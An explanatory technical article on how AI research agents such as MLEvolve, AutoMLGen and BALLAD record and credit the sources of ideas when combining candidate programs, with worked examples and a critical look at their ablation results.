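# How AI research agents record where a winning idea came from when they combine partial solutions

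## How research agents combine solutions, and what it means to say where an idea came from

AI research agents use a large language model to write programs, run them, and build on the ones that score well. They suit problems whose answers a computer can grade, such as packing shapes into a small space, multiplying matrices in fewer steps, or training an image classifier. A run may produce hundreds or thousands of candidate programs using several different approaches, and many systems put candidates from different approaches into one prompt so that the model can merge them. When a merged program is the best of the run, the people in charge may want to know which earlier attempts it came from, to understand why it works or to check what went into it.

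*EvoMaestro* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a study of an interface for watching and steering such searches, describes a four-stage loop that all existing systems share. A database stores each candidate program and its score as a node. The system selects one or more nodes to build on, usually favouring high scores, and puts their code into a prompt. The model then writes a changed program. A separate program, the evaluator, runs and scores it, and the result joins the database as a new node. The loop repeats until the run reaches a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of nodes. For the cloud version of AlphaEvolve, a research agent from Google DeepMind, Google Cloud supplies the models, the database and the software that assembles prompts, but customers must write the evaluator.

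The evaluator gives each program one or a few overall scores, which don't show which part of the program accounts for them. This matters little when each program is a small change to a single earlier one, but much more for a hybrid, a node that combines material from two or more earlier nodes.

### Tree search and evolutionary search

Research agents differ in how they choose which solutions to build on. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), working at Meta, built agents of the two main types and ran them on tasks from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site.

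Their tree search starts from a root, which is an empty or initial program, and grows branches from it. A branch is a line of nodes descending from one starting attempt. To select a node, the agent walks down from the root, moving from each node $u$ to whichever child $v$ has the highest value of

$$Q(v) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(u)}{N(v)+\varepsilon}}$$

Here $Q(v)$ is the running average of the scores credited to $v$, $N$ counts visits, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The first term favours branches that have done well, the second favours branches that the agent has rarely tried, and the constant $c$ sets the balance between them. When the walk ends, the agent expands the tree. In this expansion step, the model writes several new programs from the last node reached, and the evaluator scores them. The agent then passes each score back up the tree, adding one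 to the visit count of every ancestor on the path and updating its average. A node with an average of 0.6 after two visits rises to 0.7 when a new descendant scores 0.9, and later walks become more likely to go through it.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs, fixed in size in Toledo and colleagues' agent, and draws parents from it at random with probabilities proportional to their scores. The agent then asks the model either for a mutation, which improves one parent, or for a crossover, which combines useful elements of two. The offspring replace the lowest-scoring members. The search doesn't pass an offspring's reward back to its parents, so a parent affects later rounds only through its own score and only while it remains in the population. Once a parent drops out, only a separate log can preserve its place in the ancestry.

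AlphaEvolve, which many later systems are based on, is an evolutionary system. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) sets out the system's loop in six lines of code. The program database returns one parent program and a set of "inspirations", which are other programs from earlier in the run. A prompt sampler puts them all in a prompt with their scores. In the paper's example, the prompt lists an image classifier with an accuracy of 0.796 among the prior programs, followed by one with an accuracy of 0.862 as the current program to improve. The language model outputs a diff, which lists passages to find and their replacements. The system applies the diff to the parent, runs the resulting child and adds it to the database. OpenEvolve, an open-source system with the same design, also includes parent and inspiration programs in its prompts, according to *AgenticEvolve* (2026).

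The parent here is the primary parent, the node that the model changes to make the new one. Each inspiration is a reference, meaning any other node in the model's context at the time. Whatever the diff leaves unchanged comes word for word from the primary parent, and a file comparison can confirm it. The child has no such definite link to its references, because a new line in the diff may copy an inspiration, adapt it, or be unrelated to it. AlphaEvolve can also have the model rewrite the whole program when the program is very short or a small edit would not be enough, and then even what the child took from its parent has to be checked.

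These steps accumulate. One AlphaEvolve program for finding faster ways to multiply matrices took 15 mutations, which changed its optimizer, loss function and settings. If each of the 15 prompts had included three inspirations, up to 45 other programs could have directly influenced the result.

### Why a hybrid needs a graph

In a tree, every node except the root has exactly one parent, so a database can store the whole ancestry as one field per node. Following that field from node to node leads back to the root. But if a program takes its data handling from one branch and its training method from another, a single field can record only one of them. Storing the program twice, once under each parent, would keep both but would also count its score twice.

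A directed graph allows several arrows to lead into the same node. *AutoMLGen* (2025), an agent for machine-learning tasks, splits its arrows, or edges, into two sets:

$$E = E_T \cup E_{\text{ref}}$$

The set $E_T$ holds the edges from primary parents to their children, and $E_{\text{ref}}$ holds the edges from references. Without reference edges, the graph is an ordinary search tree. *MLEvolve* (2026) uses the same two kinds of edge, and *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) keeps separate "lineage" and "inspiration" edges so that the full ancestry of any final node remains available. In the broad sense, a node's lineage is the chain or network of earlier nodes it descends from. Because every edge runs from an older node to a newer one, no node can be its own ancestor.

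Some hybrids have no primary parent. *Evo-B&B* (2026), which evolves decision rules for optimization software, uses a crossover prompt that presents all parents as equals and tells the model not to treat any one as the backbone. The prompt also asks the model to state which parent supplied which mechanism. The answer is more informative than an arrow, but it is the model's own account, and confirming it would require comparing the programs.

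With four earlier programs in every prompt, a node in such a graph can have 4 parents, 16 grandparents and 64 great-grandparents, or 84 ancestors within three steps (fewer where they overlap). Systems also define edges differently. AutoMLGen defines a reference edge as one along which a node obtains information. In *BALLAD*, a system that chooses among several language models during a search, an edge means only that the earlier program was in the context when the model wrote the later one (Verma, Anand and Ranu, 2026). This definition is weaker, but software can record such edges with certainty.

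### Four questions in one

The question of where an idea came from can mean four things. Exposure refers to the sources that were in the model's context when it wrote the node. Inheritance is the identifiable content of a source that reached the new node. Causal contribution is the part of the score that would be missing without a given source. First appearance is the earliest place where the idea occurs.

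An invented case shows how far the answers can diverge. An agent is looking for a way to pack boxes into a truck, and the score is the percentage of space filled. The prompt contains program A as the primary parent, with a score of 80, and programs B, C and D as references. The model writes a hybrid, H, which scores 90. H keeps A's main loop and contains nothing from D. It copies B's rule for breaking ties between equally good positions and C's rule for holding back the smallest boxes to fill gaps at the end.

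The researchers then try an ablation, removing one component and measuring what changes. H still scores 90 without the tie-breaking rule but drops to 80 without the small-box rule. They also try a replay, running the saved step again with one thing altered. They leave C out of the prompt, and none of the ten reruns produces a program that has the small-box rule or scores above 81. Old files show that the rule in C was copied from E, an early program that scored 55 and was not in the prompt for H.

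| Question about H | Answer |
|---|---|
| Exposure | A, B, C and D |
| Inheritance | A, B and C |
| Causal contribution to the rise from 80 to 90 | C |
| First appearance of the small-box rule | E |

The third row needs a stated baseline. The program doesn't work without A's main loop, so measuring A's contribution by removing that loop would credit A with all 90 points. It is also hard to divide credit among components that work only in combination. The Shapley value, an averaging rule from game theory, is one way to do this.

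Exposure is the easiest of the four to record, since the software that builds a prompt can save a list of its contents. But a log of the opening prompt would be incomplete if the model can fetch more material as it works. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that consults the program database while it edits. The record can also be incomplete because ideas can reach the model through a summary, without any of the original code. A baseline agent in Toledo and colleagues' experiments, for example, adds a running summary of all previous designs to its prompts.

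Showing a model a source solution is poor evidence that its output inherited anything from that source. Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2026), in *Inheritance as an Admission Test for LLM Prompt Merge Operators*, tested this with prompts for negotiating agents rather than programs. They asked a model to move one prompt 30% of the way towards the behaviour of another, the donor, and measured the result in eight scripted situations. When the model rewrote the prompt freely, the new version moved only 10% of the distance beyond where the same method put it when asked for no movement. Appending short rules drawn from the donor's replies moved it 33%. Resemblance was also poor evidence of inheritance, because free rewriting with no donor in the context still moved the typical prompt 39% of the way towards the donor. These results come from one small model playing one game, but they are enough to show that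 a new version can resemble a source that the model never had in its context.

The natural way to test whether earlier programs contributed causally to a result is to compare with a model that has none to work from. Li (2026), in *Dictionaries, Not Darwin*, made this comparison on the task of discovering scientific equations, with 75 runs of 100 model calls for each method. Prompts containing successful parents gave a median error of 0.045 on data outside the training range, against 0.049 for fresh attempts, and each method solved 16 cases. An ancestry graph of the runs with parents would have accurately shown which programs came from which parents, even though having parents made no measurable difference. Explicit instructions to combine several parents gave a worse error, 0.200. Li's result may not carry over to every kind of search. In Chong and colleagues' negotiation game, all three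 runs that appended donor rules ended with an average above that of the best starting prompt, while none of the three free-rewrite runs did.

Removing a source from the prompt can also fail to show that the source was used. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, examined four methods that rank the passages in a prompt by their importance to the answer. They compared the rankings before and after extra training had put some of the same material into the model's weights. For one version of Llama 3, the agreement was only 0.36 to 0.43, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. A passage can lose measured importance because the model can now produce its content without it. If the small-box rule were a textbook method, the reruns without C might well have contained it, and C's causal contribution would shrink towards zero even if H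 had copied C's code exactly. *ContextCite* (2024) draws a related distinction between sources that cause a model's statement and sources that merely support it.

Identifying an idea's first appearance requires a longer record than the other three. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* that about 30% of the code lines added during 121 runs were exact copies of lines that the same search had deleted earlier. For such a line, the latest edit that added it is not its first appearance. Even the earliest occurrence within a run may not be the idea's origin, since the model could have learned the idea from its training data.

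### Search credit and the origin record

The problem of dividing credit for a success is older than language models. Minsky (1961), in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, asked how a machine that wins a game of chess could share the credit among the vast number of decisions behind the win, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Minsky argued that equal shares work only in special cases where the decisions are largely independent. The paper describes a program-writing system by Friedberg that reinforced individual instructions after each success and took about a thousand times longer than pure chance. Minsky explained this failure by arguing that credit belongs to groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines. Li's equations are a modern parallel. Given identical collections of terms, methods that judged sets of terms together solved 165 to 169 of 717 cases,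 while methods that rated each term separately solved 74 to 78.

Minsky was concerned with learning, and a learning system needs search credit, which is reward passed back to earlier nodes or models to decide where to search next. The running averages in a search tree are search credit. An origin record, by contrast, is the stored account of what a node drew on, for people or programs to inspect later. Search credit can be wrong about the history and still be useful, provided that it leads to better choices.

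BALLAD's rule for choosing models illustrates this. Verma and colleagues point out that a few models write thousands of programs, so crediting every ancestor of a good program would give the models almost equal totals. They therefore limit credit by graph distance, age and score. This is a sensible way to decide which model to call next, but it would be misleading as a history, because an ancestor beyond the distance limit gets no credit even if the winning idea began there.

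*Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026), a general search algorithm for graphs in which several paths can reach the same node, updates only the nodes on the path the current search followed. It does not update a shared node's other parents in that round. In the packing case, if the search had arrived through A, this rule would reward A but not C, the source of the whole improvement.

An origin record is an equally poor rule for steering a search. A complete record for H would list D, which was in the prompt but contributed nothing, so rewarding every entry equally would favour D as much as C. The record would also have to keep weak programs that a search has good reason to drop. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), an account of using AlphaEvolve to speed up computation on encrypted data, describes a database that accepts only correct programs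 with top-ranked scores. Under that policy, E, which scored 55, might never have entered the database, in which case an inspector could not trace the small-box rule back beyond C.

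## MLEvolve: borrowed ideas are recorded but earn no reward

MLEvolve is a research agent from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory that works on problems from past Kaggle contests. It came out in June 2026 and succeeds AutoMLGen, which largely the same team published in October 2025. In both systems, a node is a complete program that prepares data, trains a model and produces predictions. When a new program does well, both systems reward its primary parent and that parent's ancestors, but not the references it borrowed from. A branch can therefore supply the idea behind the winning program without any change in its own average reward.

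### Four ways of making a node

*MLEvolve* covers every way of making a node with one formula:

$$v_{\text{new}} = g_o(v_t, R)$$

Here $v_t$ is the primary parent, $R$ is the set of references, and $g_o$ is the operation the model carries out, such as improving a program or fixing a bug. The system adds one primary edge from $v_t$ to the new node and one reference edge from each member of $R$. The four kinds of expansion differ mainly in what $R$ contains.

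| Expansion | Primary parent | References | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary expansion | The selected node | None | By default |
| Intra-branch evolution | The selected node | Its nearest ancestors in the same branch | After three expansions in a row without a new best score for the branch |
| Cross-branch reference | The selected node | The top-scoring nodes across all branches | After the same kind of stall, but later in the search |
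| Multi-branch aggregation | The root | The best sequences of nodes from several branches | When the best score of the whole run has not improved for six steps |

Primary expansion covers ordinary drafting, improving and debugging. In intra-branch evolution, the model also reviews the branch's history. In one run on detecting eye disease from retinal photographs, a branch had stopped improving after six steps, and several attempts to make the training more robust had failed. The model reviewed this history, concluded that the network's design was limiting performance, and added a second image network alongside the first.

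The references in that kind of step are ancestors of the new node, so they already receive its reward through the primary edges. The rule against rewarding references only makes a difference in the last two rows of the table, where the material comes from outside the new node's ancestors. It matters most in aggregation, where the new node's primary parent is the root. The root is just the starting point of the search, so whatever the node inherits from earlier programs must come from its references.

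*MLEvolve* defines a reference edge as meaning that the new node "additionally incorporates information" from the reference, but its formula creates an edge from everything in $R$, whether or not the model used it. *AutoMLGen* allows up to seven references in a cross-branch step and leaves the model to choose what to reuse. The edges in both systems therefore show which references the model was given, but not which ones it used. An appendix to *MLEvolve* uses a more accurate term, "branch-exposure graph", for its analysis of which branches have appeared together in a prompt.

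AutoMLGen has one more merging step outside these four types. Near the end of a run, it combines up to six of its best solutions into an ensemble that produces the final answer, so the competition entry can be a hybrid even when the best single node is not.

### Where the reward goes

When MLEvolve chooses a node by its reward history, it walks down the primary edges from the root, using nearly the same formula as Toledo and colleagues' tree search. MLEvolve adds 1 to the parent's visit count before taking the logarithm. The main difference is that $c$, the weight on exploring little-visited nodes, falls from $\sqrt{2}$ to 0.5 during the run, so average reward gradually counts for more.

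The new program then runs, and the system gives it one of three rewards:

$$R(v)=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if it fails or produces no valid score}\\ 1 & \text{if it runs but does not beat the best score in its branch}\\ 2 & \text{if it sets a new best score for its branch}\end{cases}$$

The reward doesn't depend on the size of the improvement or on the rest of the run. A hybrid that beats every other program earns a reward of 2, the same as a program that makes a tiny gain in the weakest branch. (AutoMLGen instead compares a new program with its parent, and adds a bonus for fixing a bug.) MLEvolve then uses the reward to update the averages of the ancestors on the primary path, as in an ordinary tree search.

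Suppose branch S has a total reward of 12 over 10 visits, an average of 1.2, and branch T has a total of 9 over 10 visits, an average of 0.9. T stalls, so the system shows the model the best program from S. The model copies an idea from it into T's program, and the hybrid sets a new best score for T, which earns a reward of 2. T's average rises to 1.0 (11 over 11 visits), while S's stays at 1.2. If the reference edge had also passed the reward to S, S's average would have risen to about 1.27 (14 over 11 visits).

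The effect on the next choice would be smaller than that, because an extra visit also lowers S's exploration term. With 41 visits at the root, credit for the hybrid would raise S's selection value from 2.06 to 2.10 at the start of the run, when $c$ is $\sqrt{2}$, and from 1.51 to 1.56 at the end, when $c$ is 0.5. One missed reward would change the choice only if two branches were nearly tied, but a branch that repeatedly supplied useful ideas would lose more.

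*MLEvolve* excludes references from the reward because they represent "auxiliary information reuse rather than parent–child generation". This mostly restates the difference between the two kinds of edge and doesn't explain why reuse deserves no credit. *AutoMLGen* gives the more practical reason that the rule keeps credit assignment "stable and interpretable".

The numbers above partly support the claim about stability. If the hybrid had run without setting a new best, it would have earned 1, and passing that to S would have lowered S's average from 1.2 to 1.18. If the hybrid had crashed, S's average would have dropped to 1.0. Both systems choose cross-branch references by score and use them when a branch is doing poorly, so the strongest programs would appear in many prompts that produce no improvement. Passing every reward along every reference edge could therefore penalise a good branch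 for being consulted often. The rule also makes a branch's average easy to interpret, because it covers only the programs built directly on that branch.

Unlike MLEvolve, BALLAD passes reward back to everything in the prompt. *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) describes a third option, used to search for better solvers for a logic problem. The model that writes a new design reports how much each parent contributed, in shares that add up to 1. The system passes these shares up to all the ancestors, weakening them with distance, and counts them as visits rather than reward. More visits mean a smaller exploration bonus, so a design that many others have borrowed from becomes less likely to be chosen. Zhang and colleagues want this effect because it moves the search towards less explored designs. A branch like S would therefore lose priority when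 its idea won elsewhere, whereas in MLEvolve its priority would not change.

MLEvolve also limits the harm by sometimes choosing nodes by their own scores. For the first half of a 12-hour run, it always selects nodes with the tree-search formula. The probability of doing so then falls gradually, reaching 0.2 after about 8.4 hours. Otherwise, it picks one of the three highest-scoring nodes in the whole graph, with probability inversely proportional to rank (55% for the best node, 27% for the second and 18% for the third). This choice doesn't depend on branch averages, so a strong program in S can attract more work even though S never received credit for the hybrid.

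This does not help a program with one excellent component but a mediocre total score. A strong source can also miss out once the hybrid and its descendants push it out of the top three. A neglected branch also has less chance to recover late in a run. *MLEvolve* reports that the effective number of branches being explored fell from 4.8 early in the search to 2.8 later, while an ordinary tree search stayed near 4.3.

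### The bird-call hybrid

*MLEvolve* includes extracts from two merges on a Kaggle task in which a program detects which of 19 bird species can be heard in a recording. Most species are absent from any one recording, so a model can do well on the absences while learning little about the few birds that are present.

In the first merge, a branch had stalled while using focal loss. A loss function measures a model's error during training, and focal loss gives less weight to cases that the model already gets right. It applies the same discount to present and absent species, so the absences can still dominate. MLEvolve splits the work between a planner, which decides what to change, and a coder, which edits the program. The planner compared several reference solutions and proposed replacing focal loss with asymmetric loss, which discounts easy absences much more steeply than easy presences (the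 exponents are 4 and 1). In its plan, it recorded "Reference Solution A" as the source of the change and listed what had to stay the same, including the random seed, the data split and the core network. The coder then replaced the definition of the loss function and the line in the training loop that calls it.

The plan is a much better trace than a reference edge. The system's formula gives every reference in the prompt an identical edge, while the plan names one solution and ties it to one change. The planner also wrote the plan before the coder made the edit, so it isn't an explanation invented afterwards. The edit confirms that asymmetric loss entered the program.

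It is still the model's own account, and readers can't check it because the paper does not print the code of solution A. The label "A" is specific to that prompt, so it has to be linked to a node before anyone can look it up later. The idea may not have first appeared in A, since A's branch could have borrowed the loss function from elsewhere.

The causal contribution is even harder to judge. *MLEvolve* gives no score from before or after the change, so the extract doesn't show whether asymmetric loss helped. The plan partly justifies the change with a general claim that models using this loss do better on similar audio tasks. This suggests that the language model already knew the method from its training, so it might well make the same edit in a replay without solution A.

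In the second merge, an aggregation, the model received successful work from several branches and wrote a new program, naming the branches each part came from.

| Component of the hybrid | Branches named by the model |
|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B1, an image network, with a different method of pooling its features | 5 and 3 |
| A filter that keeps sounds between 500 and 8,000 hertz | 6 |
| A version of focal loss for several species at once | 6 |
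| Five-fold cross-validation and protection against invalid values | 1 and 4 |

These labels are less precise than "Reference Solution A", because a branch is a whole line of programs. A formal record of the hybrid would need to replace each branch number with a particular node. The first and last rows are also ambiguous, because the model credited branches 5 and 3 jointly with a network and a pooling method. Each branch may have supplied one of them, or both branches may have had both.

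The hybrid starts a new branch directly under the root, so its reward reaches only that branch and the root. The root's average never affects a choice because the root has no siblings. All five source branches keep their previous averages, and would do so even if the hybrid won the competition.

The appendix on branch exposure presents aggregation as efficient because a single merge of five branches covers all ten pairs, while two-branch prompts would need ten steps. A pair counts as covered when both branches appear in the same prompt, even if the model uses nothing from either.

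The second hybrid uses a form of focal loss, the method the planner removed in the first merge. *MLEvolve* does not state whether the two merges come from the same run, and it reports no score for either hybrid. So the two extracts can't show which loss function worked better or which of the four rows in the table mattered.

### The shared memory creates no edges

Besides references, ideas can move between branches through a memory shared across the whole search. After each valid execution, MLEvolve stores the plan, the outcome, an analysis and a feedback signal there. According to the *MLEvolve* project page, the memory also stores code and success or failure tags, and is meant to let later nodes reuse proven patterns.

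The planner first drafts a plan in plain text. The system uses the draft to search the memory, and the planner then revises the plan in light of past successes and failures. When a program crashes, the system searches for similar errors that earlier nodes resolved. To rank each record $d$, it combines a keyword search with a search by similarity of meaning:

$$\text{score}(d)=\alpha\,\frac{1}{k+r_{\text{lex}}(d)}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{k+r_{\text{vec}}(d)}$$

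Here $r_{\text{lex}}$ and $r_{\text{vec}}$ are the record's positions in the two searches, $\alpha$ sets the balance between them, and $k$ reduces the differences between neighbouring positions. The formula does not favour records from the current branch.

*MLEvolve* defines reference edges only from the set $R$, which excludes the retrieved records, so this retrieval creates no edge. $R$ is empty in a primary expansion, yet the planner can consult the memory during an ordinary improvement. For example, a third branch in the bird-call task could retrieve a record of a successful switch to asymmetric loss and make the same switch, but the graph would show the new node as descending only from its parent. The software may log retrievals in another file, but the graph defined in the paper does not record them. It also omits ideas that the system takes from a curated knowledge base of suitable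 models, a source outside the run, when it writes its first drafts.

A similar Google agent, described in *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), gives an idea of how much can be borrowed this way. It works on the same Kaggle tasks with an ordinary search tree and a shared list of lessons from earlier attempts, and it instructs the model to cite each lesson it applies. About 66% of its solutions used earlier lessons, and 63% of the lessons used for improving solutions came from a different branch. A tree of parents and children would show none of those transfers between branches. These figures depend on the model's citations being accurate, and the share in MLEvolve could be higher or lower.

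Chen and colleagues checked the lessons with a second language model, which judged that 88% of 3,611 lessons correctly linked a change in score to a change in code. They also checked 20 lessons by hand and found 90% to be correct. These checks are evidence about whether a lesson was true when the system wrote it, but they don't show that a later program which cited the lesson owed its score to it.

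MLEvolve could close most of this gap with a small change. Each memory search returns a specific list of records, so the system could save their identifiers with the new node as a third type of edge, showing which records the planner had seen. If the planner also had to name the records it used, as in *MARS*, someone could later check those claims against the code.

### How much the references help

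OpenAI's MLE-Bench contains 75 past Kaggle competitions and awards medals by comparing an agent's result with the human leaderboard. *MLEvolve* ran each task three times, for 12 hours per run, and reports medals in 65.3% of attempts, or about 49 of the 75 tasks on average, compared with 36.4% for AutoMLGen. Much of that rise could come from the language model, since AutoMLGen used DeepSeek-R1 and MLEvolve used the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a later system, won medals on 54 of the 75 tasks, but that total counts any task where at least one of three runs earned a medal, so it is not comparable with MLEvolve's average.

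A good overall result doesn't show whether borrowing between branches contributed to it, so *MLEvolve* ran ablations on nine of the tasks, switching off one mechanism at a time. The beat ratio in the table is the average percentage of human competitors that the agent outperformed.

| Version | Tasks with a medal | Medal rate | Beat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6 of 9 | 66.67% | 82.43% |
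| Without cross-branch reference | 5 of 9 | 55.56% | 75.93% |
| Without the shared memory | 4 of 9 | 44.44% | 73.58% |
| Without intra-branch evolution | 3 of 9 | 33.33% | 74.95% |

The paper does not state how many runs each row is based on, but every medal rate is a multiple of one ninth, which is consistent with one run per task. If so, cross-branch reference changes the number of tasks that earn a medal by only one.

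A difference of one task can easily arise by chance. Suppose six of the nine tasks always turn out the same way and the other three are coin flips. If the same system ran twice, the second run would win fewer medals than the first about 34% of the time. It would win at least two fewer about 11% of the time, and three fewer about 2% of the time. The result for intra-branch evolution is therefore fairly strong for such a small test, but the result for cross-branch reference is weak. The real number of borderline tasks is unknown, and more of them would make all three results less convincing.

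Medals are a noisy measure. The official *MLE-bench* page recommends at least three runs per evaluation because agents' results vary so much. A tiny difference in score can also decide a medal. *MLE-World* (2026), a study of predicting the outcomes of such experiments, gives an extreme example from a competition to identify cacti in aerial photographs. There, 150 teams share a perfect score of 1.0, so a program that scored 0.99996 won no medal.

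The beat ratio, which doesn't depend on the thresholds, also fell by 6.5 points without cross-branch reference. This is somewhat better evidence that the references helped, but a single bad run could still explain the fall. An average fall of 6.5 points over nine tasks is 58.5 points in total, so one task dropping from the 90th percentile to about the 31st would account for all of it.

Removing the shared memory lost two medals, compared with one for removing cross-branch reference, and lowered the beat ratio further. Some of that loss must come from losing the memory's help with bugs and the branch's own history, so it doesn't measure transfer between branches. Still, nothing in this test suggests that cross-branch reference, the route with recorded edges, matters more than the shared memory.

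AutoMLGen's test used more tasks but has a similar weakness. *AutoMLGen* started with a version that could look back only within a branch, then added cross-branch reference and aggregation together. With one run of each version, the medal rate on 22 easier tasks rose from 59.09% to 68.12%, or by about two tasks. But the full system averaged only 62.1% over three runs on the same tasks, which would reduce the gain to less than one task. The full system's single run was probably lucky, although the simpler version's run may have been too.

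No test isolates the mechanism behind the second bird-call hybrid. AutoMLGen's test combines aggregation with cross-branch reference, and MLEvolve's nine-task test has no version without aggregation. A larger MLEvolve test on 22 tasks removed the entire graph search, and the medal rate fell from 81.82% to 68.18%, a difference of three tasks. That version also lost the gradual shift towards the top-scoring nodes, so the drop can't be attributed to borrowing alone.

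All of these tests remove the references. Neither paper includes a version that keeps the references and also rewards them, so neither measures how giving a borrowed idea's source no credit affects the search.

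## BALLAD: reward goes back to everything in the prompt

BALLAD came out in November 2026. Unlike MLEvolve, which gives references no reward, it passes credit from a successful new program back to every program in its prompt, then to the programs in their prompts, and so on for up to four generations. The credit goes to the language models that wrote those programs, because BALLAD's purpose is to decide which model to call next.

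This decision matters because the most expensive model is not reliably the best. Verma and colleagues tested four Google models, two from the paid Gemini 2.5 family and two from the free Gemma 3 family, on five problems such as planning delivery routes and packing items into bins. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the largest and most expensive, did not come first on any problem when used alone. Mixing models also makes credit harder to assign. A weak model may write a program that a stronger model later improves into the winning one, and a rule based only on the scores of each model's own programs would give no reason to keep calling the weak model.

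### How a model earns credit

An edge in BALLAD's graph records only that a program was in the prompt when the model wrote a new one. BALLAD does not distinguish a primary parent from a reference, so all the programs in the prompt (two, in the experiments) are equally parents. If the model copies from one parent and ignores the other, both receive the same credit, because BALLAD does not test whether the model used a source.

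Before each call, BALLAD calculates a score for every model $\ell$ and picks the highest:

$$\text{Score}_\ell = \text{base}(\ell) + \alpha\,\bar{L}_\ell + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n_\ell}}$$

The base score reflects the best programs the model has written itself. It combines the model's top score with a steadier estimate, so that one lucky program doesn't dominate. $\bar{L}_\ell$ is the lineage credit, weighted by $\alpha$. The last term favours models that have written few programs so far, where $n_\ell$ is the number model $\ell$ has written and $T$ is the total budget of calls.

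Lineage credit starts from a reward, which is the amount by which a new program beats the median of the five best scores so far. If those scores are 74, 72, 70, 69 and 67, the median is 70. A new program that scores 80 gets a reward of 10. One that scores 71 gets 1, even though it isn't a record, and one that scores 69 gets nothing.

BALLAD then multiplies the reward by a discount $\gamma$ for each generation the reward goes back. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, the model that wrote a parent earns 5 and the model that wrote a grandparent earns 2.5. The experiments used 0.9, which would give 9 to a parent's model, 8.1 to a grandparent's, and 6.6 to a model four generations back.

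Each credit expires 25 rounds after the success that earned it, where a round is one choice of model and produces four programs. The ancestor's age doesn't affect when the credit expires, so an old program can keep earning credit as long as it keeps appearing in recent ancestries.

Finally, BALLAD adds up each model's unexpired credits and divides the total by the natural logarithm of the number of programs that model has written. If the parent's model has written 100 programs, its total of 5 becomes 1.09. If the grandparent's model has written 20, its total of 2.5 becomes 0.83.

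The division is meant to correct for a busy model having more programs that could appear in an ancestry, but the correction is weak. Suppose two models write equally useful programs, but one has written 400 and the other 40. Without the division, the busy model would get about ten times as much credit on average, and dividing by the logarithm only reduces this to about six times. Dividing by the number of programs would remove the advantage. The extra credit makes BALLAD more likely to call the busy model again, although the bonus for little-used models has the opposite effect. Verma and colleagues did not test other divisors.

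The reward is never negative, so a failed program doesn't reduce its ancestors' credit, and a model can't lose credit for having its programs appear in many unsuccessful prompts.

Each ancestor receives credit separately, so the total grows with the number of ancestors. With two programs in every prompt, a new program can have 2 parents, 4 grandparents, 8 great-grandparents and 16 great-great-grandparents. At a discount of 0.5, the doubling cancels the discount, and each generation receives 10 in total. At 0.9, the two parents receive 18 between them, while the 16 most distant ancestors receive 105, about half of all the credit. These totals are smaller when the same program fills several places in the ancestry. Even so, a large share can go to distant programs, which were probably written by the models the search has used most. This works against the limits on credit, which are meant to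 bring out differences between the models.

### Authors and repeated ancestors

The printed equations leave two points unclear. One is whether the model that wrote the successful program earns lineage credit for it. The credit equation starts at distance 0, which would normally mean the new program itself and would give that model the full 10. But another equation defines the set of ancestors at distance 0 as empty. The pseudocode resolves this by starting with the parents, at distance 1, so the model earns no lineage credit for its own success, though the new score can still raise its base score.

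The model that wrote a program also earns lineage credit if it wrote one of the program's ancestors. Verma and colleagues describe this credit as a reward for helping other models, but the pseudocode doesn't check that the two models differ. When one model writes most of the programs, much of the credit will go to that model for building on its own work.

It is also unclear how often an ancestor can earn credit for the same success. The equations define the ancestors at distance $d$ as everything within $d$ steps, so a parent belongs to the sets for distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Read literally, the equations would credit its model four times. The pseudocode instead moves back one generation at a time and credits a parent once, at distance 1.

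The paper's written description and its pseudocode also disagree about shared ancestors. Suppose parents P and Q both had program G in their prompts. The description awards credit for every path through the graph, and two paths lead back to G. The pseudocode collects each generation into a set, which removes duplicates, so G counts once. With a reward of 10 and a discount of 0.5, the three versions give these amounts before the division:

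| Version of the rule | Credit for P | Credit for G |
|---|---|---|
| Equations, read literally | 9.375 | 4.375 |
| Written description | 5 | 5 |
| Pseudocode | 5 | 2.5 |

The pseudocode removes duplicates only within a generation. If G were in both the new program's prompt and P's, it would earn 5 as a parent and 2.5 as a grandparent. This could happen often, since the search favours high-scoring programs and may include the same one in several prompts.

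### Whether lineage credit improves the search

Verma and colleagues measured the effect of lineage credit by switching it off (setting $\alpha$ to zero) and running both versions three times on each of three problems. The table gives the average result and its standard deviation, and lower results are better. The last row shows the results when they chose a model at random for each call.

| Version | Shortest tour | Delivery routes | Packing items as they arrive | Overall |
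|---|---|---|---|---|
| With lineage credit | 6.233 ± 0.056 | 10.685 ± 0.075 | 1.483 ± 0.276 | 6.134 ± 0.168 |
| Without lineage credit | 6.281 ± 0.130 | 10.714 ± 0.334 | 1.483 ± 0.276 | 6.159 ± 0.261 |
| Random choice | 6.243 ± 0.037 | 10.851 ± 0.087 | 2.071 ± 0.621 | 6.378 ± 0.363 |

The paper describes the result as "validating the causal coupling of models across the mutation genealogy". The numbers are too noisy to support this. Lineage credit improved the overall average by 0.025, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.13, calculated from the spreads in the table. If the runs stayed this variable, it would take roughly 300 runs of each version to tell such a small gap from chance.

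The results on individual problems are no more convincing. The gap is 0.048 on the shortest tour (standard error 0.10) and 0.029 on delivery routes (standard error 0.24). On packing, the two versions have the same average and spread to three decimal places. The paper doesn't explain this match. Both versions may have ended with equally good programs, or both rows may come from the same set of runs.

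A standard method that chooses models by their average reward beat BALLAD on the shortest tour by a similar margin, 0.039. Verma and colleagues call that difference not statistically significant because the ranges overlap, and the ranges with and without lineage credit overlap too.

The BALLAD paper also cites the delivery-route problem as evidence that sharing credit through the lineage matters. On that problem, BALLAD mostly called two models that did worse alone than the smallest Gemma model, yet it beat that model's solo result of 10.753. But the version without lineage credit also beat that result, with 10.714, so lineage credit can't be the explanation.

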